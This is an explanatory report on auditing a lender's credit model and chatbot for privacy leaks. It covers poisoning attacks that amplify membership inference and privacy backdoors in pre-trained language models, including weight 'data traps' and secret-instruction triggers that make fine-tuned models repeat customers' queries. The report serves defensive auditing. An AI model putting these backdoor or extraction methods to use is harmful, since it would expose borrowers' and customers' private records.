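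Elsewhere the paper gives the unpoisoned mean in the fourth column as 9.9%, without explaining the difference. The poisoned mean is the same in both places, so the attack helped a great deal whichever unpoisoned mean is used.

Blood Transfusion is the exception. The share of members identified fell from 1.1% to 0.2% with five copies and to zero with ten, then rose to 15.0% with twenty. The AUC rose at each step, from 0.60 to 0.64, 0.71 and 0.83. An assessor who looked only at the AUC would have reported growing exposure at ten copies, even though the attacker could not confidently identify anyone. The reason for the drop is unclear, but Wahdany and colleagues found that tables with more columns tended to leak more, and perhaps people with few recorded details look too much alike to tell apart.

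The German Credit result is the closest to the lender's case and the most worrying, but that dataset is one-fiftieth the size of the lender's. On the Adult dataset of 48,842 people, the test without poisoning identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and the paper reports no results with poisoning for tables that large.

Hiding the probabilities would not stop the attack. An attacker who sees only the predicted outcome can keep adding mislabelled copies of a person's row and count how many it takes to change the prediction. Members of the training set require more copies, because their genuine row counteracts the mislabelled ones. Across the five datasets, this method reached a mean AUC of 0.81 and identified 29.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate.

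### Learning what the attacker did not know

Poison can help an attacker infer a missing detail in a person's record, as well as confirm that a known record was in the training data. Tramèr and colleagues tried to infer people's stated gender from a model that predicts income, again using the Adult dataset. They added copies of each target's record with the wrong income, half listing the person as male and half as female. With 16 copies, the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate rose from 1% to 30%. Without poison, the attack did worse than a statistical guess from the person's other details. For marital status, the gain was smaller, from 4% to 18%, and at false-positive rates above 5% the statistical guess did better than even the poisoned attack.

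Language models can leak whole strings of text. In the 2022 study, Tramèr and colleagues hid random six-digit numbers in Wikipedia text, trained small language models on it, and ranked all million possible numbers by the probability each model assigned them. Without poison, the attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to reach the true number. In the strongest attack, the attacker chose unusual text to precede the number and planted that text 64 more times, each time followed by zeros, which reduced the median to 230. When each planted copy ended in different random characters, the poison made the attack less effective, as varied wrong labels had done with photographs.

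*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use many different wrong numbers to put the true number in a *sharp loss minimum*, where it has a low loss and every similar number has a high one. An attacker who controls the training code can do this directly by training the model away from the wrong numbers. An attacker who can only add data writes lines such as "SSN number for Alice is" followed by a wrong number, and puts a short string of odd-looking text in front. The attacker searches on a stand-in model for a string that causes ordinary training on the whole line to make the wrong number *less* likely when the string is absent. The genuine record makes the true number more likely, so the model ends up with one isolated answer. In the 2022 attack, training on varied endings instead made the model more likely to produce varied endings.

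Adding 100 poisoned lines raised the probability a small GPT-2 model assigned to one person's nine-digit number from 0.003 to 0.44. The team then targeted 100 secrets in each of nine models. With data poisoning alone, the models assigned the true number a probability above 50% for between 54% and 100% of the secrets. The rates were highest in the three Llama models, the largest of which has 13 billion weights. Unpoisoned models reached that probability for at most 1% of the secrets. (The paper's summary gives 86% as the best result for data poisoning, which does not match its own table.) Fifty lines per secret had very little effect, and 500 or 1,000 worked less well than 100, apparently because they raised the loss on similar numbers too much.

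These results call for some caution. The models went through the training data 20 times, which makes them more likely to memorise details. If the team used 100 poisoned lines for each of the 100 secrets, as its best setting suggests, it added about 10,000 poisoned lines to about 51,000 ordinary ones for the Llama models. The paper's formal definition also draws the incorrect candidate numbers from the neighbourhood of the true one, which an outsider could do only if the neighbourhood covered every number of the right length. However, its worked example uses random numbers. The paper also claims to defeat differential privacy, but its attack ranked the true number first only at settings where ε was infinite, which provide no privacy guarantee.

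The lender's credit model outputs a probability rather than text, so this attack matters mainly if the lender also trains a chatbot on customers' letters.

### What a positive result says about one person

Suppose the lender's own 30,000 customers live in a region of three million adults. A supplier who knows nothing else should start by giving the neighbour a 1% chance of being among them. By Bayes' rule, the chance after a positive test is

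P(member | positive) = (0.01 × TPR) ÷ (0.01 × TPR + 0.99 × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. With the 2022 rates for CIFAR-10, the unpoisoned test gives 0.0007 ÷ (0.0007 + 0.00099), or about 41%. With eight poisoned copies, the result is 0.0059 ÷ (0.0059 + 0.00099), or about 86%.

The table shows the same sum for 100,000 people in the neighbour's position, of whom 1,000 are members.

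| Test, at 0.1% false positives | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical record, no poison | 70 | 99 | 41% |
| Typical record, 8 copies | 590 | 99 | 86% |
| Safest records, no poison | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Safest records, 4 copies | 430 | 99 | 81% |

Poisoning also makes a negative result more informative. For a typical record, a negative result lowers the supplier's estimate from 1% to 0.93% without poisoning and to 0.41% with it.

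The false-positive rate matters as much as the number of members found. In the German Credit experiment, 20 poisoned copies let the test find 99.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1,000 of 100,000 people tested were members, the test would flag 998 members and 990 non-members, so a flagged person would have only about a 50% chance of being a member. An assessor who reports that "the attack finds nearly everyone" should give the false-positive rate in the same sentence.

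The starting chance also matters. If the supplier has seen a letter from the lender on the neighbour's table and starts at 50%, a positive result raises his estimate to 98.6% without poison and 99.8% with it. Poison then adds little certainty to a positive result, but it raises the chance of getting one from 7% to 59% if the neighbour is a member. All of these figures use error rates measured on photographs or a small credit table, so the lender needs to measure its own.

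### Running the audit

The assessor needs to find out whether anyone has used this attack on the lender's model, and how much the model would leak if someone did.

To look for an existing attack, the assessor should start with the training file. A random audit of 1,000 of the 50,000 records has about an 85% chance of missing all eight copies of the neighbour's application. Sorting the file by every field except the outcome puts exact copies next to each other in seconds, and a looser search finds near-copies. Some repeats have ordinary causes, such as an old entry left in the file after a correction, so the assessor should check each conflicting pair against a bank statement. The assessor should also list the borrowers who repaid but whom the model rates as almost certain to default, because mislabelled copies drove the probability of the true answer close to zero in the 2022 experiments.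 That list will also include correctly recorded borrowers who repaid unexpectedly.

To measure the stored model's leakage, the assessor needs records known to be absent from its training data, such as 10,000 genuine loans from the same period that the lender held back. A false-positive rate of 0.1% allows the test to wrongly identify ten of these loans as training data. With only 500 loans, the same rate would allow 0.5 errors, so the result would be meaningless.

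A first check that takes little compute is to divide the model's average loss on these held-back loans by its average loss on the training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that this ratio closely tracks the success of the likelihood-ratio test. However, an attack on one person would barely change an average over 50,000 records, so a low ratio is evidence only against general leakage.

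The full test uses 128 shadow models, each trained with the lender's settings on a random half of the 60,000 loans. The same models can be used to test every person's record, because each record is in the training data for about half of them.

A separate trial estimates what a dishonest supplier could achieve. Working only on test copies, the assessor picks 250 borrowers, adds eight copies of each one's record with the wrong outcome, and trains another 128 models in the same way. The 250 should include borrowers who look very ordinary, because poisoning exposed the safest records most. The assessor attacks each model in turn, which gives 32,000 tests, about 16,000 of them on models trained without the person's genuine record. A 0.1% false-positive rate allows about 16 errors among those. The results describe the lender's training method, not the stored model. The 2,000 false records could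 also interfere with one another, so the trial is worth repeating with 50 borrowers, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

The costs depend almost entirely on how long one training run takes.

| Step | Training runs | If a run takes 2 minutes | If a run takes 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for copies with conflicting outcomes | 0 | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes |
| Ratio of losses | 0 | Minutes | Minutes to hours |
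| Likelihood-ratio test of the stored model | 128 | 4.3 hours | 32 days |
| Poisoned trial | 128 | 4.3 hours | 32 days |

The times assume one machine. The full audit is easily worth running on a small credit model. For a large one, the assessor can use the *offline* version of the test, which trains shadow models only without the person's record and checks whether the victim's answer is unusually high compared with theirs. *GLiRA* (2024) notes that this uses less information but avoids training new models for each new person. In the poisoned trial, a single threshold with 16 copies per borrower may do almost as well as 128 shadow models. For a model such as TabPFN, the assessor only has to swap the rows in the table and run more queries, with no retraining.

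The assessor should report the true-positive rates with and without poison at the same false-positive rate, for example "6% of members without poison and 48% with eight false records each, at 0.1% false positives". A large difference is a reason to restrict who can add records, even if the file looks clean. A low result for the stored model does not show that a suspect file is free of poison, because an attacker can also poison data to make membership tests give wrong answers, as demonstrated in *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025).

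## Testing whether an altered pre-trained model leaks fine-tuning data

A lender worried about poisoned records can discard the supplier's file, trace every remaining loan to a real borrower and fine-tune only on those loans. Its model can still expose the borrowers, because fine-tuning starts from weights that somebody else trained. Those weights partly determine how much each record changes the model, so whoever sets them can make chosen records have an unusually large effect without touching the lender's data. Researchers call this a *privacy backdoor*.

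Fine-tuning the model on the lender's own machines does not prevent leakage. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) warns that people commonly mistake local training for a privacy barrier. The records stay on the lender's machines, but outsiders can still query the finished model.

### Giving chosen records an abnormal loss

The attack that Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, described needs a list of target records and some ordinary data of the kind the victim will use. The attacker takes a clean pre-trained model, trains it a little further and republishes it. For image models, the extra training minimises

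α × (average loss on ordinary records) − (1 − α) × (average loss on target records),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the model useful, and the second drives up the loss on the targets. The victim then fine-tunes in the normal way. If a target is in the fine-tuning data, its loss drops steeply. If it is absent, its loss stays high.

Suppose the lender fine-tunes a clean pre-trained model, and the finished model gives the neighbour a 90% chance of repaying if his record was in the fine-tuning data and 88% if it wasn't. An outsider could learn little from such a small difference. An altered pre-trained model might give him a 0.25% chance before fine-tuning, a loss of about 6. Fine-tuning could then raise his chance to 74% with his record in the data but only 2% without it, and an outsider would be able to tell the two cases apart with one query.

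Raising the loss worked much less well on language models, possibly because it is hard to push their loss as high. For these models, Wen and colleagues changed the minus sign to a plus, so that the extra training made the model memorise the targets. Fine-tuning then reinforces the targets that are in the victim's data, while the model partly forgets the others, so their loss rises.

The table shows the share of members identified at a 1% false-positive rate, and the quality of the model when fine-tuned from a clean pre-trained model and from an altered one. Lower loss is better.

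| Data | Starting model | Members identified, clean | Members identified, altered | Quality, clean → altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CLIP | 2.6% | 13.1% | Accuracy 96.2% → 95.7% |
| ImageNet photographs | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% | Accuracy 75.0% → 74.8% |
| Wikipedia text with planted personal details | GPT-Neo-125M | 4.9% | 87.4% | Loss 3.19 → 3.19 |
| MIMIC-IV hospital notes with planted patients | ClinicalBERT | 2.4% | 93.3% | Loss 1.48 → 1.28 |

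The hospital result is the most dramatic and needs the most careful interpretation. The targets were invented patients with rare diseases, and there were only 150 planted records, so a 1% false-positive rate allows at most one error per run. The altered model also stood out before fine-tuning. Its loss on hospital notes was 1.42, compared with 5.01 for the clean model, probably because the attacker's extra training had included similar notes. A downloaded model is worth investigating if it performs surprisingly well on the lender's task before the lender has trained it.

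GPT-Neo-125M is a tiny language model with 125 million weights, but the attack also worked on larger versions with up to 2.7 billion. Each planted record appeared ten times in the Wikipedia text, which makes memorising easier. Showing outsiders only the five most likely next words and their probabilities cut the 87.4% to 44.8%. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights cut it to 32.6%, still far above the 2.0% for an adapter on a clean model.

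The attack was less effective in a later test. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated it on news articles with Llama2-7B and identified 9.6% of members, compared with 8.2% without any attack. They found that the attack had lowered the loss of both members and non-members.

Rashid and colleagues' own method uses *unlearning*, which means training a model to do badly on particular records. They made the model unlearn slightly altered copies of the target records so that fine-tuning would fit the originals more tightly. This reverses the common practice of adding altered copies to the training data to keep a model from memorizing the exact originals. On the news articles, the method identified up to 24% of members. On text with planted personal details, the best result rose from 19.2% to 61.6%, but the fine-tuned model's perplexity rose by a fifth, from 9.15 to 11.03.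 Rashid and colleagues call such changes negligible, though a lender with a clean model for comparison could well notice.

The same approach helps an attacker extract text. Given the first fifth of each of 500 texts containing personal details, an attacker using an altered Llama2-7B could complete 32 word for word, up from 8 with the unaltered model. With a smaller GPT-Neo model, the number rose from 42 to 103.

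### Trapping whole records in the weights

An attacker who can read the fine-tuned weights may not need to know any records in advance. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, a separate paper with the same main title, planted "data traps" that store records during fine-tuning. A trap is one unit of the network, which computes

h = max(0, w·x + b)

from an input x, using its weights w and a constant b. The attacker sets w and b so that very few inputs make h positive. When one does, a training step with learning rate η changes w by −ηg·x and b by −ηg, where g measures how the loss responds to h. Dividing the first change by the second leaves x, the record itself.

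Suppose an application has two entries, 0.4 and 0.7, and ηg is 0.5. The step changes the two weights by −0.20 and −0.35 and the constant by −0.50. The attacker knows the original values and reads the final ones from the published model, then divides each weight's change by the constant's change to recover the entries, −0.20 ÷ −0.50 = 0.4 and −0.35 ÷ −0.50 = 0.7.

Later training would normally blur these numbers, so Feng and Tramèr designed each trap to switch off for the rest of training after it catches its first record. This works if the model misclassifies that record, which happens with probability 1 − 1/C when there are C classes. A trap therefore works about 99% of the time with 101 classes of photograph, but only half the time with the lender's two classes, "repaid" and "defaulted". Failed traps can also ruin a larger network, so the main experiments used fewer traps than classes.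 Under that rule, the lender's model could have only one trap.

The attack recovered recognisable greyscale photographs from an image model and nearly complete questions from BERT, a small language model. The traps built into the models lowered their accuracy, and the study covered only fine-tuning that updates the whole model.

An attacker who can only query the fine-tuned model can use a simpler design, in which one unit responds strongly to one chosen record and to nothing else. Fine-tuning changes that unit's outgoing weights only if the record is in the data, so the attacker learns with certainty whether it was. With this backdoor, leakage came close to the mathematical limit set by differential privacy, which undermines the common argument that weak guarantees are acceptable because real leakage tends to be far below that limit. The paper concludes that values of ε above 8 are unsafe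 when the starting weights come from an untrusted source.

### Recovering customers' questions from open language models

A more recent attack requires neither the target records nor the final weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to repeat a user query from their training data verbatim when given a secret instruction and the query's first word. After a victim fine-tuned such a model on new queries, the same instruction made it repeat queries from the new data. The attacker can guess the opening words, since the 50 most common in public data began 88.5% of the queries in one test set and 96.4% in another.

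The tests covered four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. Under realistic conditions, the attacker recovered at most 76.3% of the queries exactly. An attacker who knew every opening word recovered 94.9%. The backdoor barely changed the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. Using an adapter made little difference to the leak, but training for more rounds made it worse.

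How much data leaks depends on whether the lender fine-tunes the model to predict both the customer's question and the reply, or only the reply. The training library that Zhang and colleagues used trains on both by default. When they trained the model to predict only the replies, the average overlap between the attacker's output and real queries fell from 29.8% to 5.2%. A lender that fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' letters should check this setting first.

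The attackers in these studies need quite different things.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker alters | What the attacker needs later | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | The target records and some similar data | Weights, by extra training | The model's probabilities for each target | Which targets the victim used |
| Rashid and colleagues | The target records, or how they begin | Weights, by unlearning | Losses or generated text | Which targets the victim used, or the rest of their text |
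| Feng and Tramèr, data traps | Roughly what the inputs look like | Individual weights, by design | The fine-tuned weights | Whole records, but not which ones in advance |
| Feng and Tramèr, single target | One exact record | Individual weights, by design | The model's output for that record | Whether the victim used it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Common opening words | Weights, by extra training | A large amount of generated text | Customers' queries |

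### Comparing the suspect model with a trusted one

The assessor can measure the leak without knowing how an attacker might have caused it. They plant invented records in the fine-tuning data, fine-tune both the suspect model and a trusted one on that data, and check which model exposes the planted records more. If the lender downloaded a repackaged copy, the trusted model should be the original publisher's signed release. A different model of similar size is a worse comparison because clean models also differ in how much they memorise.

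1. Invent 1,000 loan applications with plausible details and outcomes.
2. Make 17 training sets, each containing the lender's loans and a different random half of the invented ones.
3. Fine-tune the suspect model and the trusted model on every set with the same settings and random seeds, which gives 34 test models.
4. Treat each model in turn as the victim and the other 16 from the same start as shadow models for the likelihood-ratio test.
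5. Compare the true-positive rates for the two starts at a 1% false-positive rate, then delete the test models.

Wen and colleagues also used 16 shadow models in their image experiments. Each victim lacks about 500 of the invented records, so the 17 victims trained from one set of starting weights provide about 8,500 tests on non-members, and a 1% false-positive rate allows about 85 errors. If the test identifies 5% of planted records in victims trained from the trusted weights and 30% in those trained from the suspect weights, the assessor has good evidence that the suspect weights increase leakage. An innocent difference in earlier training could have a similar effect, so this result doesn't prove sabotage, but the lender should not use the suspect weights in either case.

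The best argument for planting records is that privacy backdoors can also expose records the attacker did not target. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-Neo-125M, the attack identified 66.4% of non-target records of the same kind, compared with 87.4% of targets and 4.9% without the attack. (The paper prints these figures as fractions with a percent sign, evidently by mistake.) The comparison also uses the lender's real fine-tuning method, because adapters weakened some attacks but not others.

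It is important to fine-tune the model before testing it, because inspecting the downloaded file alone could miss a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes such backdoors in image models, though they do not target privacy. The attacker suppresses them before release, and they become active once the victim fine-tunes the model.

On one machine, all 34 training runs take 68 minutes at two minutes each, or eight and a half days at six hours each. For a large language model, the assessor can judge membership from the loss alone, as Wen and colleagues did for text, and fine-tune each of the two starting models once. That takes 12 hours at six hours a run, but one pair of runs gives a much rougher result.

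### What planted records miss

The invented borrowers may not resemble the attacker's targets. None of the 1,000 would trigger a backdoor built for one exact record, so the two models would appear equally safe.

The assessor doesn't know the targets but has every record that the model could leak. Each of the 17 training sets can therefore also leave out a different random half of the lender's 60,000 real loans, including the 10,000 it held back from training. Each borrower is then in the data for about half the runs, so the assessor can check whose presence changes the suspect model's answers far more than the trusted model's. This needs no extra runs. Some of the 60,000 borrowers will stand out by chance, so the assessor should repeat the test with new random halves on the 50 who stand out most.

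A check that takes even less computation is to run the lender's real records through both models before any fine-tuning. An attack that gives targets an abnormal loss has to do so before the model is released, so a borrower whom the trusted model rates at 90% and the suspect model at 0.25% is worth investigating. Wen and colleagues did not try this check, and it might miss an attack that works through altered copies of a record.

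Neither version of the comparison reliably finds a backdoor that needs a secret instruction. Zhang and colleagues asked for training queries in different words from the attacker's. This recovered 26.7% of the queries from a backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one, a gap that an assessor would notice. But when they trained a model whose secret instruction was a string of nonsense, the assessor's plain request recovered only 6.2%, while the attacker could still recover 35.9%.

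Query-based tests also miss data traps, because the attacker reads them from the weights. The traps matter little if the lender never releases its weights. If it plans to release them, the assessor of a simple network can do the attacker's division on each unit and check whether any result matches a training record.

Some publishers ship code with their weights, and that code can steal data even if the weights are clean. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* describes code that picks out secrets such as access keys while the victim fine-tunes. A comparison that runs the weights with the lender's own code would not reveal this, so someone has to read any code that came with the download.

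### How realistic the threat is

All these results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers acted as both attacker and victim. A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a victim would see only ordinary-looking queries and might never learn that a record had leaked.

An attacker could distribute an altered model through a public site such as Hugging Face, which hosted about 500,000 models in 2024 and let anyone with an account upload one. Altering the model took only 1,000 to 3,000 steps of extra training in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Training data can also contain information worth stealing. *Secret Stealing Attacks* cites a 2024 inspection in which South Korea's privacy regulator found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) studies privacy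 backdoors when several parties fine-tune a shared language model.

An attacker faces considerable practical obstacles. They have to get a particular victim to choose the altered model, and the strongest membership results involved small models. Li and colleagues, who weren't testing for privacy leaks, found that attacks that directly edit weights had less effect on modern language models than on earlier ones. Extracting queries also takes many requests. Zhang and colleagues drew 2,000 responses for each opening word, or 100,000 for 50 words, and a lender that limits and logs requests would have a fair chance of noticing.

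For the lender's credit model, the most plausible attack is a membership test on a few named people. If the neighbour had a 1% chance of being a customer before the test, a positive result would raise it only to about 49%, even at the rates in the hospital experiment. A chatbot fine-tuned on customers' letters is a bigger worry, because an attacker could recover the letters without knowing who wrote them. If the lender can run only one full comparison, it should test the chatbot. It should start both models from signed original releases instead of repackaged copies.

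## Judging whether the harms make one another worse

Suppose the lender's model fails every test: the approval gap has grown, small changes to a form reverse decisions, and a membership test identifies far too many of the borrowers in the training data. An assessor who writes that these harms "compound" could be making any of three different claims.

- *Common cause*: one compromise produces several harms. Eight copies of the neighbour's application marked "defaulted" make it easier to detect that he is a customer, and they also teach the model to refuse him.
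- *Knock-on effect*: one harm makes another easier to cause. An outsider who has recovered some of the lender's training records can build a better imitation of the model, then use it to search for forms that fool the original.
- *Interaction*: two causes together do more damage than the sum of what each does alone.

To test for a common cause, the lender retrains without the suspect records and checks whether both harms disappear. To test for a knock-on effect, it changes only the first harm and checks whether the second changes too. To test for an interaction, it compares four models: one with neither harm, two with one harm each, and one with both.

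### Measuring an interaction

Call the two causes A and B, and choose one harm to measure. Write H₀ for its level with neither cause present, H_A and H_B for its level with one of them, and H_AB for its level with both. The interaction is

I = H_AB − H_A − H_B + H₀.

The last term is needed because H_A and H_B both include the harm a clean model does, so subtracting both removes that harm twice.

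Suppose A is the supplier's file, B is the downloaded model, and the harm is the share of members that a membership test identifies at a fixed false-positive rate. The test identifies 2% with a clean file and clean weights, 10% with only the suspect file, 8% with only the suspect weights, and 30% with both. The interaction is 30 − 10 − 8 + 2 = 14 percentage points. If each of these four figures is typically off by 2 points because of random error, the interaction is typically off by 4, so 14 points would be convincing, but 5 could easily be random error.

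The formula works for only one kind of harm at a time. An assessor can't add a 20-point gap in approval rates to a 10% identification rate, so saying that "the harms together exceed their sum" is meaningless without specifying which harm increased.

Percentages are also misleading near their limits. If each cause alone raised identification from 5% to 60%, the two together would have to identify 115% of members to match the sum of their separate effects, so the interaction would be negative however strongly the causes reinforced each other. A common remedy is to replace each percentage p with its log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which has no upper limit. On that scale, causes with no interaction would have produced 32% in the first example. The measured 30% is slightly less, so the 14-point interaction disappears.

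The log scale has a good theoretical justification for membership inference. *From Multiplicity to Vulnerability* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies firms that train several models on the same records, as the lender would if it also built a fraud detector. It proves that when the models leak independently, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add. Suppose each of two such models gives an output that is ten times as likely if the neighbour is a customer as if he isn't. The table shows what an outsider would conclude from two starting points.

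| Starting chance | After one leak | After both | Interaction in points | Interaction in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | +32.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | −32.8 | 0 |

Each of the two leaks contributes exactly the same evidence in both rows, even though they seem to reinforce each other in the first row and interfere with each other in the second.

Real leaks usually overlap, so they add up to less than independent leaks would. Huang and colleagues express the combined strength of k models as a number between 1 and k. For equally strong leaks, it is k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between them, so two leaks with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.33 independent ones. Their tests used photographs of celebrities and models that nobody had tampered with. The attacker started with a model that classifies gender. Adding a model that judges noses raised the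 attack's AUC by 0.158, while adding one that detects hats raised it by only 0.017.

The choice of scale matters for the best-known claim of an interaction in this field, which comes from a 2019 skin-lesion attack that changed the input and the model together. With both changes, the probability of the wrong diagnosis was above 0.8, more than the sum of the 0.25 and 0.4 from each change alone. But if an untouched model gave that diagnosis a probability of 0.05, two causes with no interaction in log-odds would reach about 0.81. An assessor should report both scales, because percentage points show how many people are harmed, while log-odds are better for judging whether the causes reinforce each other.

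### Overfitting and memorisation as a common cause

If the harms shared a known cause, the lender could measure that cause and worry less about each combination. In their survey *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) conjectured that shared causes, overfitting and memorisation, explain why a defence against one risk often raises or lowers another.

*Overfitting* is a property of the whole model. It is the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, though Duddu and colleagues usually measure it as the difference in accuracy. Memorisation concerns a single record. For record i, with application xᵢ and outcome yᵢ, in a training set S,

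mem(i) = P[a model trained on S predicts yᵢ for xᵢ] − P[a model trained on S without record i predicts yᵢ for xᵢ].

Each probability is the fraction of repeated training runs that give a correct prediction. If 96 of 100 models trained with a borrower's record predict his outcome correctly, compared with 30 of 100 trained without it, his memorisation score is 0.96 − 0.30 = 0.66.

This version of the score counts only the predicted outcome. If a borrower's predicted chance of repaying rises from 80% to 96% when his record is in the training data, he scores close to zero, because models trained with and without his record both predict "repaid". A likelihood-ratio test could still detect that his record was used, so a low score does not guarantee privacy.

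Overfitting and memorisation can occur separately. Duddu and colleagues showed this with a small neural network and synthetic data. When they added noise to the test records only, the network overfitted without memorising. When they moved the two classes of training records closer together but kept the test classes well apart, it memorised without overfitting. They expect both in real applications. The lender's model may therefore have memorised some borrowers even if it is equally accurate on old and new loans.

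The survey then lists factors that affect the two properties and links them to particular risks. Three of those factors are relevant to the harms in the lender's case.

| Factor | Evasion | Membership inference | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| More rare records | Easier, because deceptive inputs work better in rare classes | Easier, because models memorise unusual records | Worse, because models memorise more outliers |
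| Records closer to the decision boundary | Easier, because a smaller change crosses it | Easier, because memorised records tend to be near it | No link listed |
| Larger differences between groups in the model's outputs | No link listed | No link listed | Worse |

Rare records are the only factor listed in the survey as linked to all three harms. That link is loose, because Duddu and colleagues use "rare" to mean records from classes with few examples, and they point out that the people in these records may not belong to a minority group. Group differences are linked to unfairness almost by definition, since the statistical parity difference measures unequal outputs.

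Most of the links come from separate studies of different models, and the survey marks which have experimental support, which have theoretical support and which are conjectures. Its claim that watermarks (hidden patterns that prove who owns a model) increase privacy risks is a conjecture based on an analogy with poisoning. When two factors predict opposite effects, the user has to use expert knowledge to decide which one dominates, which makes the framework hard to prove wrong. Poisoning matters most here, but the framework has too few suitable factors to predict how five of the seven defences affect it.

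Duddu and colleagues tested two new predictions on US census records. They chose these two because they already had the code. The first was that making a model fairer would make it harder to reconstruct people's records from its outputs. As predicted, the reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95 with ten inputs per person, but fairness made almost no difference with 20 or 30. The second was that publishing explanations of a model's decisions would reveal the make-up of its training data. Using the explanations alone, an attacker could usually tell whether women made up half of the training records or some other share.

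Both predictions held up, but neither experiment measured evasion or membership inference. The authors say their framework suggests "correlation and not causation". The framework is a sensible list of things to check, but it is too weak to justify skipping any of the separate tests.

### Why small groups leak more

The link between rarity and membership inference has much better support. *Effects of Differential Privacy and Data Skewness on Membership Inference Vulnerability* (2019) reports an experiment in which pictures of cars were less exposed than the average picture when every class had equal numbers. As the researchers cut the number of cars in the training data, the remaining cars became steadily easier to identify as training examples. Because the researchers controlled how rare the cars were, this is evidence that rarity caused the increase.

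In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in records about people. They ran three membership inference attacks on ten versions of six public datasets, including German credit records. They split each dataset into four subgroups by protected group and outcome, and the smallest subgroups were consistently the most exposed. They say this supports Kulynych and colleagues' earlier conclusion that minorities are more vulnerable to membership inference.

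Suleymanov and colleagues also offer a derivation. For a model with smooth outputs, such as logistic regression, the effect of one record on the model's score for that same record is roughly

Δᵢ ≈ (1/n) × ∇sᵢ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ.

Here n is the number of training records, ∇ℓᵢ is the pull that record i exerts on the weights, H measures how firmly all the records together hold the weights in place, and ∇sᵢ is how strongly the score responds to the weights. Now suppose the groups look different enough that only a group's own n_g records hold the weights that matter to it. The group then contributes only a share n_g/n of H. Inverting H multiplies the effect by n/n_g, and the result is

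Δᵢ ≈ (1/n_g) × ∇sᵢ · H_g⁻¹ · ∇ℓᵢ,

where H_g is the average for that group alone. The signal is inversely proportional to the size of the group. If 8,000 of the lender's 50,000 records belong to the smaller group and 42,000 to the larger, each person in the smaller group would leave a signal about five times as strong, other things being equal. This is a first-order approximation, and it doesn't strictly apply to the decision trees in the same study.

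The formula also suggests that poisoning should hurt small groups most. Mislabelled copies increase a genuine record's pull, ∇ℓᵢ, which would then multiply the larger signal that small groups already have. The 2022 poisoning experiments on photographs suggest the opposite, because poisoning made the safest pictures far easier to identify but barely affected the most exposed ones. Those experiments did not compare small and large groups of people, so the question remains open for loan records.

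An assessor can miss unequal exposure by using one threshold for everybody. In *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness*, Chang and Shokri (2020) attacked models trained on synthetic data in which the smallest subgroup made up about 2% of the records. The attack was right about that subgroup 52.9% of the time with a single loss threshold and 61.8% of the time with a separate threshold for each subgroup, compared with 50% for guessing.

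The group most exposed to a privacy attack can also be the one the model serves best. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes an attack that infers a missing detail about a person instead of their membership in the training data. The attack inferred marital status correctly for 85.9% of women and 62.4% of men, and the model under attack was also more accurate for women (92.4%) than for men (81.4%). The researchers did not find the same relation between accuracy and exposure for race.

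### What fairness constraints do to privacy

A lender that discovers a large approval gap will probably consider retraining with a fairness constraint, but the constraint can increase the privacy risk. Chang and Shokri tested this on synthetic data by requiring the model to make errors at nearly equal rates in both groups. Only about 25 of the 1,250 training records belonged to the smallest subgroup. The constraint raised the model's training accuracy on these records from 50.1% to 78.8%, partly because the model memorised them about twice as much. The attack's accuracy on them rose from 61.8% to 69.2%, and for one person in the data it rose from 63% to 93%.

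The result on real law school records is more troubling, because the subgroup with the largest increase in exposure saw almost no improvement in the model's decisions. These students had the rarer, unfavourable outcome and made up 2.7% of the data. The constraint raised the model's accuracy on them from 43.4% to 54.3% in training, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new students. Meanwhile, the attack's accuracy rose from 71.1% to 81.8%.

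Judging by the group sizes, these students were white. The constraint compared them with non-white students who had the same outcome, and the original model had been even less accurate for the white students. The loss of privacy fell on a small subgroup that was hard for the model to learn, so it is too simple to say that fairness reduces minorities' privacy. A lender can't identify that subgroup from race or gender alone.

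The effect was much smaller in simpler models. With decision trees limited to five levels, the attack's accuracy on the same students rose only from 56.1% to 58.3%. With 15 levels, it rose from 87.4% to 95.5%. Adjusting a finished model's decisions instead of constraining its training lowered the risk. On the invented data, however, it did so by cutting accuracy for another subgroup from about 85% to 48%.

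The 2026 study by Suleymanov and colleagues found no general rule. A training constraint of the same family gave the largest reductions in privacy risk for random forests, which combine many decision trees, but did poorly on single trees and neural networks. No method lowered the risk in every case. The methods kept overall accuracy within 1 to 3 points of the original but changed accuracy for individual subgroups by as much as 33 points. Both studies mainly report an attack's average accuracy, which is a poor measure of how many people an attacker could identify at a very low false-positive rate. Neither study used compromised models.

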